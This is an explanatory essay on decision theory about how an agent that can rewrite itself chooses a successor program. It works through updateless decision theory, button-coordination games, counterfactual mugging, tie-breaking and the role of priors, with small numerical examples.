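# Do an Agent's Values Determine Which Program It Should Become?

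## What it means for values to pick out a successor

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes. People, companies and chess programs are all agents in this sense. Decision theorists mostly take the agent's way of choosing as given and study what it should do next. But an agent that can rewrite the program that makes its choices, or build another machine and hand over to it, must first decide which program will act from then on. That program needs a response to every situation it might meet, including many that will never come up.

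The agent can judge the candidates only by its present values. If it let each candidate rate itself, a program that cares only about tomatoes and one that cares only about cucumbers would each approve of its own plans, and the agent would learn nothing about which to install. Waiting to see what its later self thinks is no better, because that self will be whichever program the agent installed. The present values might pick out one successor, rank several as equally good, or leave the choice undecided until someone adds to those values.

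### The terms and the basic rule

A greenhouse controller will do as an example. It reads a moisture sensor and can either open the water valve or leave it shut.

An *observation* is all the information the agent has when it acts, including its memory. For the controller, that is a reading of "dry" or "wet"; if it also remembered yesterday's reading, it would have four possible observations. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. "Water on dry, leave on wet" is a policy, but "water on dry" alone is not, because it assigns no action to "wet". A *program* is code that computes a policy, such as a single if-statement or a two-row table. The *successor* is the program that acts after the agent has modified or replaced itself, whether or not it runs on the same machine. New code on the controller's chip would count, and so would a second controller in the shed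 that takes over the valve.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it, say 10 for thriving plants, 4 for waterlogged ones and 0 for dead ones. The *prior* is the probability the agent gives each possible world before observing anything, here 40% for dry soil and 60% for wet. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 10 or 4 has an expected utility of 7.

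With these in hand the basic rule is short: choose the program whose policy has the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over every history E that the world might have.

Here f is a policy, M(f, E) is the probability that history E occurs if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent calculates EU(f) for every policy, keeps the policy f\* with the highest expected utility, and returns f\*(X) when it observes X. The choice of f\* doesn't depend on X, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

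The controller has two observations and two actions, so it has four possible policies. The sensor is wrong one time in ten, whether the soil is wet or dry. Plants thrive if the controller waters dry soil or leaves wet soil alone. They die if it leaves dry soil alone, and they sit in water if it waters wet soil.

| Policy | Average if the soil is dry | Average if the soil is wet | Expected utility |
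|---|---|---|---|
| Water on "dry", leave on "wet" | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.24 |
| Always water | 10 | 4 | 6.40 |
| Never water | 0 | 10 | 6.00 |
| Leave on "dry", water on "wet" | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.16 |

This case is easy because the agent chooses before it has observed anything. An agent that rewrites itself later has already learned a good deal, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should use its prior or consider only the possibilities its observations haven't ruled out. The rule as McAllister states it uses the prior.

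The rule comes from a question Wei Dai (2009) asks in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If you were an AI's decision algorithm, and had your own source code S and a string of bits X containing all your memories and sensory data, how should you choose an output Y? "Run S" does not answer the question, because you are trying to find out what S should have been in the first place. An ordinary agent could at least fall back on doing whatever it is disposed to do, but an agent that can rewrite its dispositions cannot justify its choice that way.

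The term M(f, E) is the weak point in the formula because it requires the agent to know what would happen if it ran a policy that it may never run. The usual way to estimate the probability of a result given an action is to divide the joint probability of the result and the action by the probability of the action. If the agent already knows that it won't take the action, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

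Reasoning by proof instead of probability causes a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with an agent that cares only about money and chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice leads to, and it takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five pays more. Given enough time to search, it takes the five, because it can prove the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose a proof of this statement exists. The agent will find it and take the five, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove this by inspecting its own code. By Löb's theorem (1955), if a system can prove that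 a proof of some statement would guarantee its truth, then it can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

If the choice were between two candidate successors instead of two bills, an agent could install the worse one because it had proved that the better one is worthless. The rule is therefore only as good as the agent's account of what would follow from each policy. Much of the disagreement between *decision theories*, which turn values and beliefs into a choice, is about that account.

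### Ranking, best policy, best program

The claim that an agent's values determine its successor can mean at least three things, which are easily confused. It may mean that the values rank the candidate policies, so that for any two the agent can say which is better or that they are equally good. It may mean that a single policy ranks highest. Or it may mean that a single program ranks highest.

Whether the values give a ranking depends on what they include. A *value specification* is a written description of what the agent wants. It contains at least a utility function, and some accounts also include the prior. In the greenhouse example, two controllers could have the same utility function but give dry soil different probabilities, 30% for the first and 50% for the second. For the first, never watering has an expected utility of 7 and always watering 5.8. For the second, always watering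 has an expected utility of 7 and never watering 5. The controllers therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders. If only the utility function counts as values, then values alone do not rank these policies.

An agent's values can pick out a single best policy without ranking all the others. "Water on dry, leave on wet" beats the other three policies at every prior that puts the chance of dry soil between 1/16 and 27/32. Someone who knew only that the controller's prior lay in that range could not rank always watering against never watering, but would still know which policy to install.

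An agent's values can also rank every policy without any policy being best. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that much utility, naming a higher number always does better. When the observations and actions are finite in number, so are the policies, and at least one must have the highest score, though others may tie with it. The number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations, which grows quickly. A controller with two possible actions that observes its last ten two-valued readings has 1,024 possible observations, and its number of policies has 309 digits.

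A best policy does not determine a best program, because many programs compute the same policy, and a utility function that depends only on what happens to the plants ranks them equally. There may also be no program that computes the best policy. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguish the "agent function" from the "agent program" and point out that in any non-trivial environment no real program implements the best function, since a machine usually can't work out the best action before the next observation arrives. A chess program that searched every line of play to its end would pick the ideal move in each position, but it would move far too late to play well. The policy a program computes therefore depends on the machine and the time available as well as on the code. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian define *bounded optimality*, a standard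 that applies directly to programs, under which the best program is the one that does best when it runs on the given machine.

These distinctions matter little for the greenhouse, but they matter a good deal when the claim is that a rational agent "would turn itself into" some particular thing. An argument can establish a ranking without establishing a best policy, and even if there is a best policy, more than one program could implement it.

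### The future self as one more thing to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in their 2013 work on agents that approve the construction of agents like themselves, treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which the new agent replaces the old one. An agent that leaves its code unchanged is then also choosing a successor. It must evaluate its present program by the same expected-utility calculation as every other candidate.

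Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion by considering whether an agent is inside or outside the world it acts on. Their character Alexei plays a video game from outside it. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he can treat himself as an indivisible atom. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve or damage her own parts. Her self of next week is a physical thing whose properties depend partly on what she does today, and in that respect it is like a tool she might make or a colleague she might train. This is why they claim that the future self "is not privileged". For such an agent, they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and making sure that its own goals stay the same.

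People tend to resist the idea that an agent's ordinary continuation has no privileged status over an edited copy, perhaps because a person can change over time without effort but cannot copy herself and edit the copy. An agent that runs as code may find both equally easy. The idea still holds if the agent, like most people, cares about its own survival and would not accept a stranger with the same goals as a substitute. Its utility function then includes a term for its own survival, and it can use that function to judge successors just as it would use any other.

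An agent decides exactly what its successor will be, but if the successor is more capable, it controls what happens afterwards. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that should keep its purpose after its founders are gone. They give two reasons why it is hard. First, the agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants, so it can hand on only an incomplete value specification. Second, delegation is useful only if the successor can act with some freedom and learn things its maker did not know, so the agent cannot check each action in advance. Some researchers have looked for proofs that an agent of a given design will keep choosing successors of the same design.

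### An agent as a search for its program

Some theorists go further and deny that an agent is its program. On their view, an agent is a behaviour that is still developing. Its current code is a provisional attempt at that behaviour, and the agent is looking for a better program even while its code stays the same. If the better program turns up on another machine, that machine may have a stronger claim to be the agent than the original hardware running the original code.

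On a more cautious view, an agent at any one instant is a program, and an agent that lasts is a chain of programs, each with the goal that the future contain something much like itself. This view and the view that an agent is a search can lead to different choices. If likeness to the present program matters, an agent might reasonably turn down an improvement because it is too great a change. If the agent is a search, likeness matters only if the agent's values include it, and the present program has no special standing except that it came first.

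The search picture fits Wei Dai's question fairly well, since both rule out "Run S" as an answer. One weakness is that the present program has to carry out the search, with whatever faults it has. If it judges the candidates badly, there is no truer agent behind it to correct the mistake. The search also needs a target, which only the agent's values can supply. If those values don't distinguish between two candidates, someone who holds this view has to accept that it is unsettled which one the agent was looking for and so, in a sense, which one it is.

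The next eight cases come from decision theory and work on self-modifying agents. Each changes one part of the greenhouse set-up, such as what the agent remembers or whether somebody can predict it, and is small enough to work through in full.

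## Two buttons and an erased memory

An experimenter asks an agent to press either a red button or a green one, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to choose again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent learns these payoffs at the start and remembers them throughout. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this case to distinguish two versions of one decision theory, only one of which guarantees the $10.

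The agent has two possible observations, "start" at its first press and "again" at its second. An observation includes memory, but the experimenter has wiped the agent's memory, so "again" doesn't include which button it pressed before. No policy can therefore make the second press depend on the first. That leaves four policies.

| Press on "start" | Press on "again" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
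| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |

If the agent cares only about money and chooses its successor before the experiment begins, it will install green on both. The two mixed policies tie for last place, so the tie doesn't affect its choice.

### One response at a time

An agent can go wrong here if it works out its two responses separately. Wei Dai's original proposal, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, has the agent do exactly that. Decision theorists now call it UDT 1.0, short for updateless decision theory. In McAllister's notation, an agent that observes X gives each possible action Y the score

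EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over every history E,

and takes the action with the highest score. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that history E occurs if the agent responds to X with Y. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's overview of the theory, presents the rule as a small change to evidential decision theory. An evidential agent averages utility over the possibilities that fit both its action and its observation. UDT 1.0 leaves out the observation, so the agent averages over everything in its prior that fits the action.

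To fill in M, the agent needs a probability for its other press. Suppose it observes "again" and gives probability q to its policy pressing green on "start", and that q doesn't depend on which button it presses now. Then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), which are equal at q = 1/3. At q = 1/4, green is worth $2.50 and red $3.75, so the agent presses red. If on "start" it also gives probability 1/4 to pressing green on "again", the calculation is the same, so it presses red both times and gets $5.

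Changing only one press would not help, since pressing red once and green once yields nothing. Game theorists call a pattern of moves like this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own move. If we treat the two presses as two players with the same interests, pressing green twice is an equilibrium, and so is pressing red twice. Such games are called Hi-Lo games, and they are a well-known problem for game theory, which has trouble explaining why rational players would choose the option that is obviously better for everyone.

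The agent can do even worse. Suppose its prior gives an 80% chance that it presses green on "start" and a 20% chance that it presses green on "again". On "start", it considers the 20% chance of green on "again", values green at $2 and red at $4, and presses red. On "again", it considers the 80% chance that it pressed green on "start", values green at $8 and red at $1, and presses green. It does the less likely thing both times and earns nothing.

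These failures, which lose the agent money, are possible because the experimenter truthfully tells it that this is the second time. Demski and colleagues point out that if the two situations looked identical, UDT 1.0 would select green every time, because it would have one observation and one response to choose, worth $10 if green and $5 if red.

A defender of UDT 1.0 can object to the assumption that q stays fixed. One program computes both presses, so the agent might reasonably treat its current press as evidence about the other. If it thinks the two will match with probability m, whichever colour it chooses, green is worth 10m and red 5m, so green is better for any m above zero. Red is better only if the agent thinks a match is more than twice as likely after red as after green. Dai had been relying on correlations of this kind. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug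 in UDT1)* (2010), he wrote that he had assumed making the choices separately would produce the best overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample.

The defence shows that UDT 1.0 agents with suitable beliefs about themselves press green. But the same rule leads agents with other beliefs to press red, and it doesn't specify which beliefs an agent should have. The problem is even clearer for an agent that reasons by proof. When it observes "again", it looks for a theorem of the form "if I press green on this observation, I get $x". It has no obvious way to prove one, because the payoff also depends on the other press, but it can easily prove "if my policy is green on both observations, I get $10".

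### The whole policy at once

Dai's 2010 repair, UDT 1.1, is the rule from the greenhouse example. It scores every policy by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), finds the best one, f\*, and returns f\*(X). It uses the observation X only in that last step.

The four policies score 10, 5, 0 and 0. On "start" the agent calculates that pressing green twice is best, so it presses green. On "again" it has forgotten the calculation, but the only effect is that it has to repeat the work. It gets the same answer and presses green. It doesn't need a belief about its other press because each policy it evaluates already specifies both.

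A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already described something close to this. The agent should return the output its creator would have entered for its present input, given enough time to fill in a giant table with the best output for every input. An agent choosing a successor is in the creator's position, and a successor that runs UDT 1.1 behaves as if it were reading from the table. Demski and colleagues note that a UDT 1.0 agent facing such coordination problems would have an incentive to turn itself into something more like UDT 1.1.

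The same failure can occur without memory loss. In the overview's example, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. A UDT 1.0 agent that treats the two answers as independent takes the $10 if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it would take $20 on the other side. A UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20. The agent's response to the side that didn't come up affects what it earns. The same is true in counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must pay now for a reward it would have received had a coin landed differently.

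In January 2011 Dai wrote up a further version, UDT2, to deal with some of UDT 1.1's problems. In *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* he says he is not very happy with that one either.

### When two policies are equally good

If the payoff for pressing red twice rises to $10, pressing red twice and pressing green twice pay the same, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to prefer either as its successor's policy.

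The agent has a reason to avoid mixing the tied policies. Suppose its successor runs UDT 1.1 afresh at each press and tosses a coin whenever it finds a tie. The two tosses will disagree half the time, so it expects only $5. If it always takes the tied policy that comes first in the alphabet, it gets $10. It also gets $10 if the agent tosses the coin once, before the experiment, and writes the result into the successor's code. The agent's values therefore favour having a fixed rule for breaking ties, but no particular one.

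The rule has to choose between policies, because a rule that chooses between single actions may fail. In Dai's own counterexample, two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each outputs A or B, and they do well only if their outputs differ. The two best policies are "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks its copy is equally likely to output either letter, A and B look equally good to it. If it then breaks the tie alphabetically, both copies output A and they lose. If a UDT 1.1 agent breaks the tie between the two best policies alphabetically, both copies choose "A on 1, B on 2", so their outputs differ and they win.

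### Observations that never come

Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but there is a third possible observation, the message "this is the third time". The agent is certain that it will never receive this message, but its policy must still assign an action to it. Two of the eight possible policies pay $10. Both choose green on "start" and "again", and they differ only in whether they choose green or red on "third". With ten such messages, there would be 1,024 equally good policies.

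An agent that updates on what it observes cannot compare the two responses to "third", because it would have to divide by the probability of observing "third", which is zero. An updateless agent can compare them, and it finds them equally good. Dai's 2009 post explains that when such an agent receives an input, it can leave out of the sum any world that never calls it with that input, provided that what happens there is also logically independent of its output.

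A response is free when nothing the agent cares about depends on it, which isn't guaranteed even if the observation that prompts it has zero probability. Suppose the agent in the coin example is certain that the coin will land heads. It will never observe tails, but the people running the experiment still simulate its response to tails and pay it nothing if the answers differ, so that response is not free. The response to an almost certain observation can also be free, if the experimenter asks the agent to press a button that isn't connected to anything.

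If the agent's prior was wrong and the "third" message does arrive, the successor will do whatever the agent wrote for that case. The agent's values gave it no reason to write one thing rather than another.

### Many programs for one policy

Even when pressing green twice is the only best policy, the agent has to choose which code to install. It would earn $10 with a single line that always presses green, a table with two rows, or a program that runs the whole UDT 1.1 calculation each time.

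Demski and colleagues state the general point as an assumption they call Policy Fairness. If two policies have the same effective behaviour, they have the same expected utility. Effective behaviour takes self-modification into account. One policy might press green on "start" and rewrite its own response to "again" so that it becomes green, while another presses green both times. If the rewriting makes no other difference to the outside world, their effective behaviour is the same. A world that punished agents for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair. Their theorems about when UDT agents have no wish to modify themselves need some such assumption, since otherwise the world could punish agents for staying as they are.

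The choice of program starts to matter once the payoff depends on how the program runs. If computing time costs one cent a second and the full calculation takes two seconds, a program that recalculates at each press earns $9.96 over the two presses, while a one-line program that responds almost instantly keeps nearly the whole $10. The experimenter might also read the code and pay a bonus for neatness, which would make the problem unfair. It is less clear whether charging for computing time is unfair, because a slow press could count as a different action or as the same action by a slower program.

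The programs may also be less alike than they seem. If the experimenter might announce different payoffs, the announcement is part of what the agent observes. The program that recalculates would respond to it, while the one-line program would still press green. The two programs compute the same policy only if the list of possible observations includes just one announcement.

### The prior as part of the values

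With the original payoffs, UDT 1.1 can find the best policy without beliefs about the outside world, because every policy leads to a known payoff. The exact utilities don't matter either, as long as $10 ranks above $5 and $5 above nothing. Most choices of successor are harder. Suppose the wiring may be crossed. If it is, pressing green twice pays nothing, pressing red twice pays $10, and mixed presses still pay nothing.

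| Policy | Wiring straight | Wiring crossed | Expected payoff if straight has a 3/4 chance | Expected payoff if straight has a 1/2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green twice | $10 | $0 | $7.50 | $5.00 |
| Red twice | $5 | $10 | $6.25 | $7.50 |

Pressing green twice is best if the chance of straight wiring is above 2/3, and pressing red twice is best if it is below. As with the greenhouse controllers, a value specification that omits the prior doesn't determine the ranking, and here it rules out only the mixed policies.

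Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policy is best. For example, if we count in cents and add 300 for taking part, the figures in the 3/4 column become 1,050 and 925, and green twice is still the best policy.

Multiplying the utilities by different numbers in different worlds affects the ranking, but a change in the probabilities can cancel the effect. For example, an agent might give each kind of wiring a 1/2 chance, but value money at one and a half times the usual rate if the wiring is straight and at half the usual rate if it is crossed. For this agent, pressing green twice is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and pressing red twice is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.25. An agent that values money equally in both worlds and gives straight wiring a 3/4 chance would get the same figures. The first agent cares three times as much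 about what happens if the wiring is straight, while the second thinks straight wiring is three times as likely as crossed. They would install the same successor, because only the product of probability and utility enters the sum.

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) compares four accounts of what a prior means. It might express beliefs about which possible world is real, or about which of many real worlds one is in. It might measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and the prior might express how much one cares about each. Every account has trouble explaining why the numbers should be what they are, because a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance but any particular prior contains some information. Dai leans towards the fourth account because probabilities are always multiplied by utilities in the end, and people are "allowed" to have arbitrary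 values.

A reader objected that this makes wishful thinking rational. If no fact settles which worlds deserve weight, an agent could give it all to worlds where everything turns out well. The reply was that most people do not care only about those worlds. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. This seems right about what people care about, but it defends ordinary priors only for people who already have ordinary concerns. An agent whose concerns matched the wishful prior would be making no mistake by its own standards.

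Dai's 2009 design goes further and doesn't require a separate prior. He gives the agent a list of the worlds it cares about and a utility function over combinations of histories, one history for each world. A prior with a utility function for each world is the special case in which what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another. Only the general design can represent an agent that wants the experiment to go well under at least one kind of wiring, no matter which.

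Some probabilities remain even in the general version, because the agent is still uncertain about what programs will do, including its own. The q that led the UDT 1.0 agent to press red was such a probability. It is much harder to treat q as a measure of concern. An agent with q = 1/4 would then care mostly about cases in which its own program presses red elsewhere, but what its program does elsewhere is a fact the agent could work out. If beliefs about such facts could count as concern, any error in reasoning could be described as an unusual preference.

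### Ranking policies directly

A value specification could simply rank the policies by preference, without mentioning worlds, probabilities or money. In the original button case, the ranking would put green twice first, red twice second, and the two mixed policies tied for last. An agent needs only this ranking to choose a successor. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the ranking, and neither does trading probability against concern as in the wiring example.

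This approach is attractive partly because the ordering refers only to what the agent receives and does, so a theorist doesn't have to say first what the world is ultimately made of. The theorist can add a model of the world later and restate the ordering as a preference among outcomes.

It is much less clear where the ordering would come from. Watching an agent reveals at most the policy it follows, not how it ranks the others. Suppose two agents press green twice. One may rank red twice second because it pays $5, while the other likes green so much that it ranks red twice last. An agent may also press a button because of a fault or a lack of computing time, and an observer can't tell those causes from preferences by its behaviour. Some people would add that they can't say what they prefer until they know what reality is like. A supporter can answer that the process through which they would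 find out could define the ordering, but nobody has yet shown how to extract such a definition from a person.

There are also far too many policies for anyone to list in order, even for the greenhouse controller that observes its last ten readings. Some compact rule has to generate the list, and a prior with a utility function is a convenient one.

### Breaking ties

One could try to break the tie by giving every observation a small probability, so that any response could affect the expected payoff. For the "third" message, this requires describing a world in which it arrives. If that world has a 1 in 1,000 chance and pressing red there pays an extra dollar, red on "third" raises the expected payoff by a tenth of a cent, which breaks the tie. If green pays the extra dollar instead, the tie breaks in favor of green, and if neither does, the tie remains.

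Making the chance smaller doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. Suppose there are two such worlds, one that rewards red and another that rewards green by the same amount. If their chances are one in a million and two in a million, the successor should press green on "third". If the chances are reversed, it should press red. The method therefore adds comparisons among very unlikely worlds to the value specification. It can also change responses that were already settled. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a world that pays $100,000 for red twice is worth $100, far more than the $5 advantage of green twice. The method also doesn't settle the case in which green twice and red twice both pay $10, unless the added worlds favour one colour.

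A preference for shorter programs would choose between equivalent programs as well as between policies. The single line that always presses green is shorter than a program that makes an exception for "third", so the preference would select both that line and its policy. But length depends on the programming language. When green twice and red twice have the same payoff, the program for red is shorter in a language that spells out the colours, while the program for green is shorter in one that writes green as 0 and red as 10. Dai's essay on probabilities raises a similar problem for the universal prior, which treats the world as the output of a universal computer running on random input. The prior depends on which universal computer one chooses, and he asks where the information for that choice is supposed to come from.

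The strength of the preference for shortness also matters. If the agent subtracts a tenth of a cent for every character of code, it will give up money to save characters, and it now values shortness for its own sake. If it considers length only to break exact ties, it never gives up any money, but a difference of a billionth of a cent between two programs makes length irrelevant.

The agent could instead keep its present program unless another is strictly better. This would stop it from rewriting itself back and forth among equally good programs. The UDT 1.1 theorem of Demski and colleagues does not rule out such rewriting, since it shows only that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. This tie-breaking rule needs no new worlds and no choice of programming language, but it makes the result depend on where the agent started. Suppose two agents have the same utility function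 and prior, but one began with "always green" and the other with "always red". If both policies pay $10, each agent would keep the one it began with.

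## Paying after the coin has landed

Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this, and knows that Omega is honest. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

This is counterfactual mugging, with the figures that Demski and colleagues use. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks for $100, the possible reward is $10,000, and the agent will never meet Omega again. A comment under Nesov's post points to a similar case that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 and credited to Josh Korff. In that case, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day and decides whether to give to the beggar. The dispute is about a single toss,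 because paying is easy to defend when the tosses repeat. Over a hundred tosses, an agent that pays loses $10 about fifty times, gains $100 about fifty times, and ends up roughly $4,500 ahead.

| Response to the request | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives tails a probability of zero, so the $100 drops out of its calculation and it refuses to pay. An updateless agent still uses the $45 and pays, even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will receive nothing.

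### Installing a program that pays

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself an hour before the toss. It doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so whether or not it is the kind of agent that updates, it calculates that becoming a program that pays would gain it $45 on average. It would give up any amount under $45 to make the change. This is true even of an agent that counts only what its actions cause, because Omega makes its prediction after the rewrite. An agent that updates is therefore not *reflectively stable* here, meaning it would change itself if it had the chance.

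A contract would work as well as a rewrite. Nesov imagines the agent agreeing to pay a third party $1,000 if it refuses Omega. With the smaller figures, any penalty above $10 would be enough. He then rules out such a contract by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed. An updateless agent needs neither the contract nor the rewrite, because it already responds as it would have committed itself to respond.

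The successor shouldn't give money to everyone who asks. One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the reward is $100, and the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to playing Omega's game. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. The response to Omega matters even in worlds where Omega never appears, and the prior determines how much those worlds count. Other readers replied that a being who rewards agents that would have paid is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel, which is true if the prior gives them equal weight.

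### What updating leaves out

To update on an observation, an agent deletes from each option's expected-utility sum every world that the observation rules out, then divides what remains by the probability of the observation. Dividing every sum by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so only the deletion can change which option the agent prefers.

In the mugging, an agent that updates on heads deletes the tails world, which leaves ½ × (−10) = −5 for paying and 0 for refusing. Dividing by ½ turns the −5 into −10, and the agent refuses. A second agent never updates, but its utility function no longer includes what happens on tails. It also gets −5 for paying and 0 for refusing, so it refuses too. Their behavior after seeing heads would not show which agent had updated and which had stopped caring about tails.

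In this sense, an agent that updates forgets a component of its values. It can remember every detail of the game, including the $100, but the tails world no longer has any weight in its choices, although the original agent cared about it as much as about heads. The updated program has no reason to restore that weight, since by its own reckoning a program that pays would cost it $10 and gain it nothing. Demski and colleagues compare the updateless agent to a utilitarian whose population is its own possible selves, and who takes $10 from one of them so that another can have $100.

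Whether "forgetting" is a fair word depends on what the prior represented. If it represented how much the agent cared about each world, the agent learns from seeing heads which world it is in but has no reason to care less about the other. If it represented a belief about which single world is real, the agent has corrected that belief and still wants money, as it always did.

### When updating does no harm

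Updating causes no trouble for the greenhouse controller. A "dry" reading has probability 0.42, and after it the probability of dry soil is 6/7. Watering is then worth about 9.14 and leaving the valve shut about 1.43, so an agent that updates will water. After a "wet" reading, leaving the valve shut is worth about 9.31 and watering about 4.41, so the agent will leave it shut. This is the same policy that was best before any reading, and its value of 9.24 is the average of 9.14 and 9.31, weighted by the probabilities of the two readings.

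The general condition comes from splitting expected utility by observation, as Demski and colleagues do:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o), summed over every observation o.

Here φ is the supposition that the agent gives a certain response to one particular observation, say "dry". Suppose φ has no effect on how likely any observation is, and no effect on how well things go after the other observations. Then the only part of the sum that varies with the response is the expected utility after "dry", which is exactly what an updating agent maximises. Demski and colleagues report that Dai had noted similar conditions in 2009, in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*

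Counterfactual mugging fails the condition because paying on heads raises the value of tails from nothing to $100. Threats fail it because the agent's response to an observation changes how likely that observation is. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which Alice must decide whether to be someone who punishes Bob if he steals from her. Suppose a theft costs her $100, punishing it costs another $50, and Bob steals half the time from people who don't punish but only 5% of the time from people who do. A policy of punishing costs her 0.05 × $150 = $7.50 on average, while a policy of not punishing costs 0.5 × $100 = $50. But once Bob has stolen, an Alice who updates considers only the extra $50, so she doesn't punish him.

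An agent can also get both kinds of information in one problem. In a variation by Demski and colleagues, Omega's coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the real one. The payments are as before. How the agent should use the practice flips depends on how Omega predicts its behavior.

In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice flips. The response to one run of flips then affects nothing that happens after a different run, so the agent can consider each run separately. If a run makes the probability of heads h, paying after it is worth

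−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h,

which is positive when h is below 10/11. With all biases equally likely at the start, k heads in n practice flips make the probability of another head (k + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads in a row h is 9/10 and paying is worth a dollar. After nine it is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent. After ten it is 11/12, paying loses 83 cents on average, and the agent should refuse. It updates on the practice flips, but not on the real flip. If it did that too, it would refuse after every run.

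In Version B, Omega doesn't look at which practice flips came up. On tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying when asked, averaged over every run the agent might have seen. Let w be the chance that an agent facing the request has seen a particular run. The coin is fair on average across the biases, so Omega makes its request half the time, and paying after that run costs ½ × 10 × w = 5w. Paying also raises the chance of the reward by w, which is worth ½ × 100 × w = 50w. The gain is therefore 45w for every run, however lopsided, and the gains from all the runs add up to the original $45.

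An agent that has seen ten heads in a row should therefore refuse in Version A and pay in Version B, although it has the same evidence about the coin in both. The evidence is relevant to the choice in Version A because Omega takes it into account when making its prediction.

### The case for refusing

The agent knows that the coin landed heads. No one will ever receive the $100, and Omega won't return. If the agent pays, it makes itself poorer for the sake of a world that doesn't exist.

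*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) turns this thought into a general position. It defends evidential agents that update on everything they learn, including facts about their own place in the world, such as being awake now. Its author sees no reason to decide as if the coin had not yet been tossed, and says that the world where it fell the other way "simply doesn't exist". An agent that can commit before the toss should still commit to paying, because making a commitment is itself an action. If heads comes up, that agent pays because it can no longer refuse. An agent that is "born into" the problem after heads should refuse. The author finds no inconsistency, because each agent takes the best action open to it.

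Nobody in this dispute denies that an agent choosing a successor before the toss should choose one that pays. The disagreement is about whether an agent that missed that chance should pay after the coin has landed.

One objection to the kind of agent the essay discusses is that it can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In a case the essay adapts from Briggs (2010), scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday, offer a woman called Beauty a bet, and put her to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the wakings apart. In round numbers, Sunday's bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, so it is worth $1.50 and she accepts. At each waking they offer another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. On waking, Beauty thinks tails twice as likely as heads, because tails brings two wakings. She also knows she will give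 the same answer at both of them, so she counts the $6 win twice, as $12. The bet seems worth ⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12, or about $1.67, and she accepts again. She loses $2 overall whether the coin landed heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 12).

The author answers that Beauty would commit on Sunday to taking only the first bet if she could. If she couldn't, she wakes with good evidence for tails and is offered a bet that is favourable on that evidence, and she never faces a choice in which a sure loss looks like the better option. This is a fair defence of each decision taken alone, but Beauty still loses the $2, and anyone picking her program on Sunday would pick a different one. The author grants that it isn't an error to take it as a basic principle that choices should be best by some prior.

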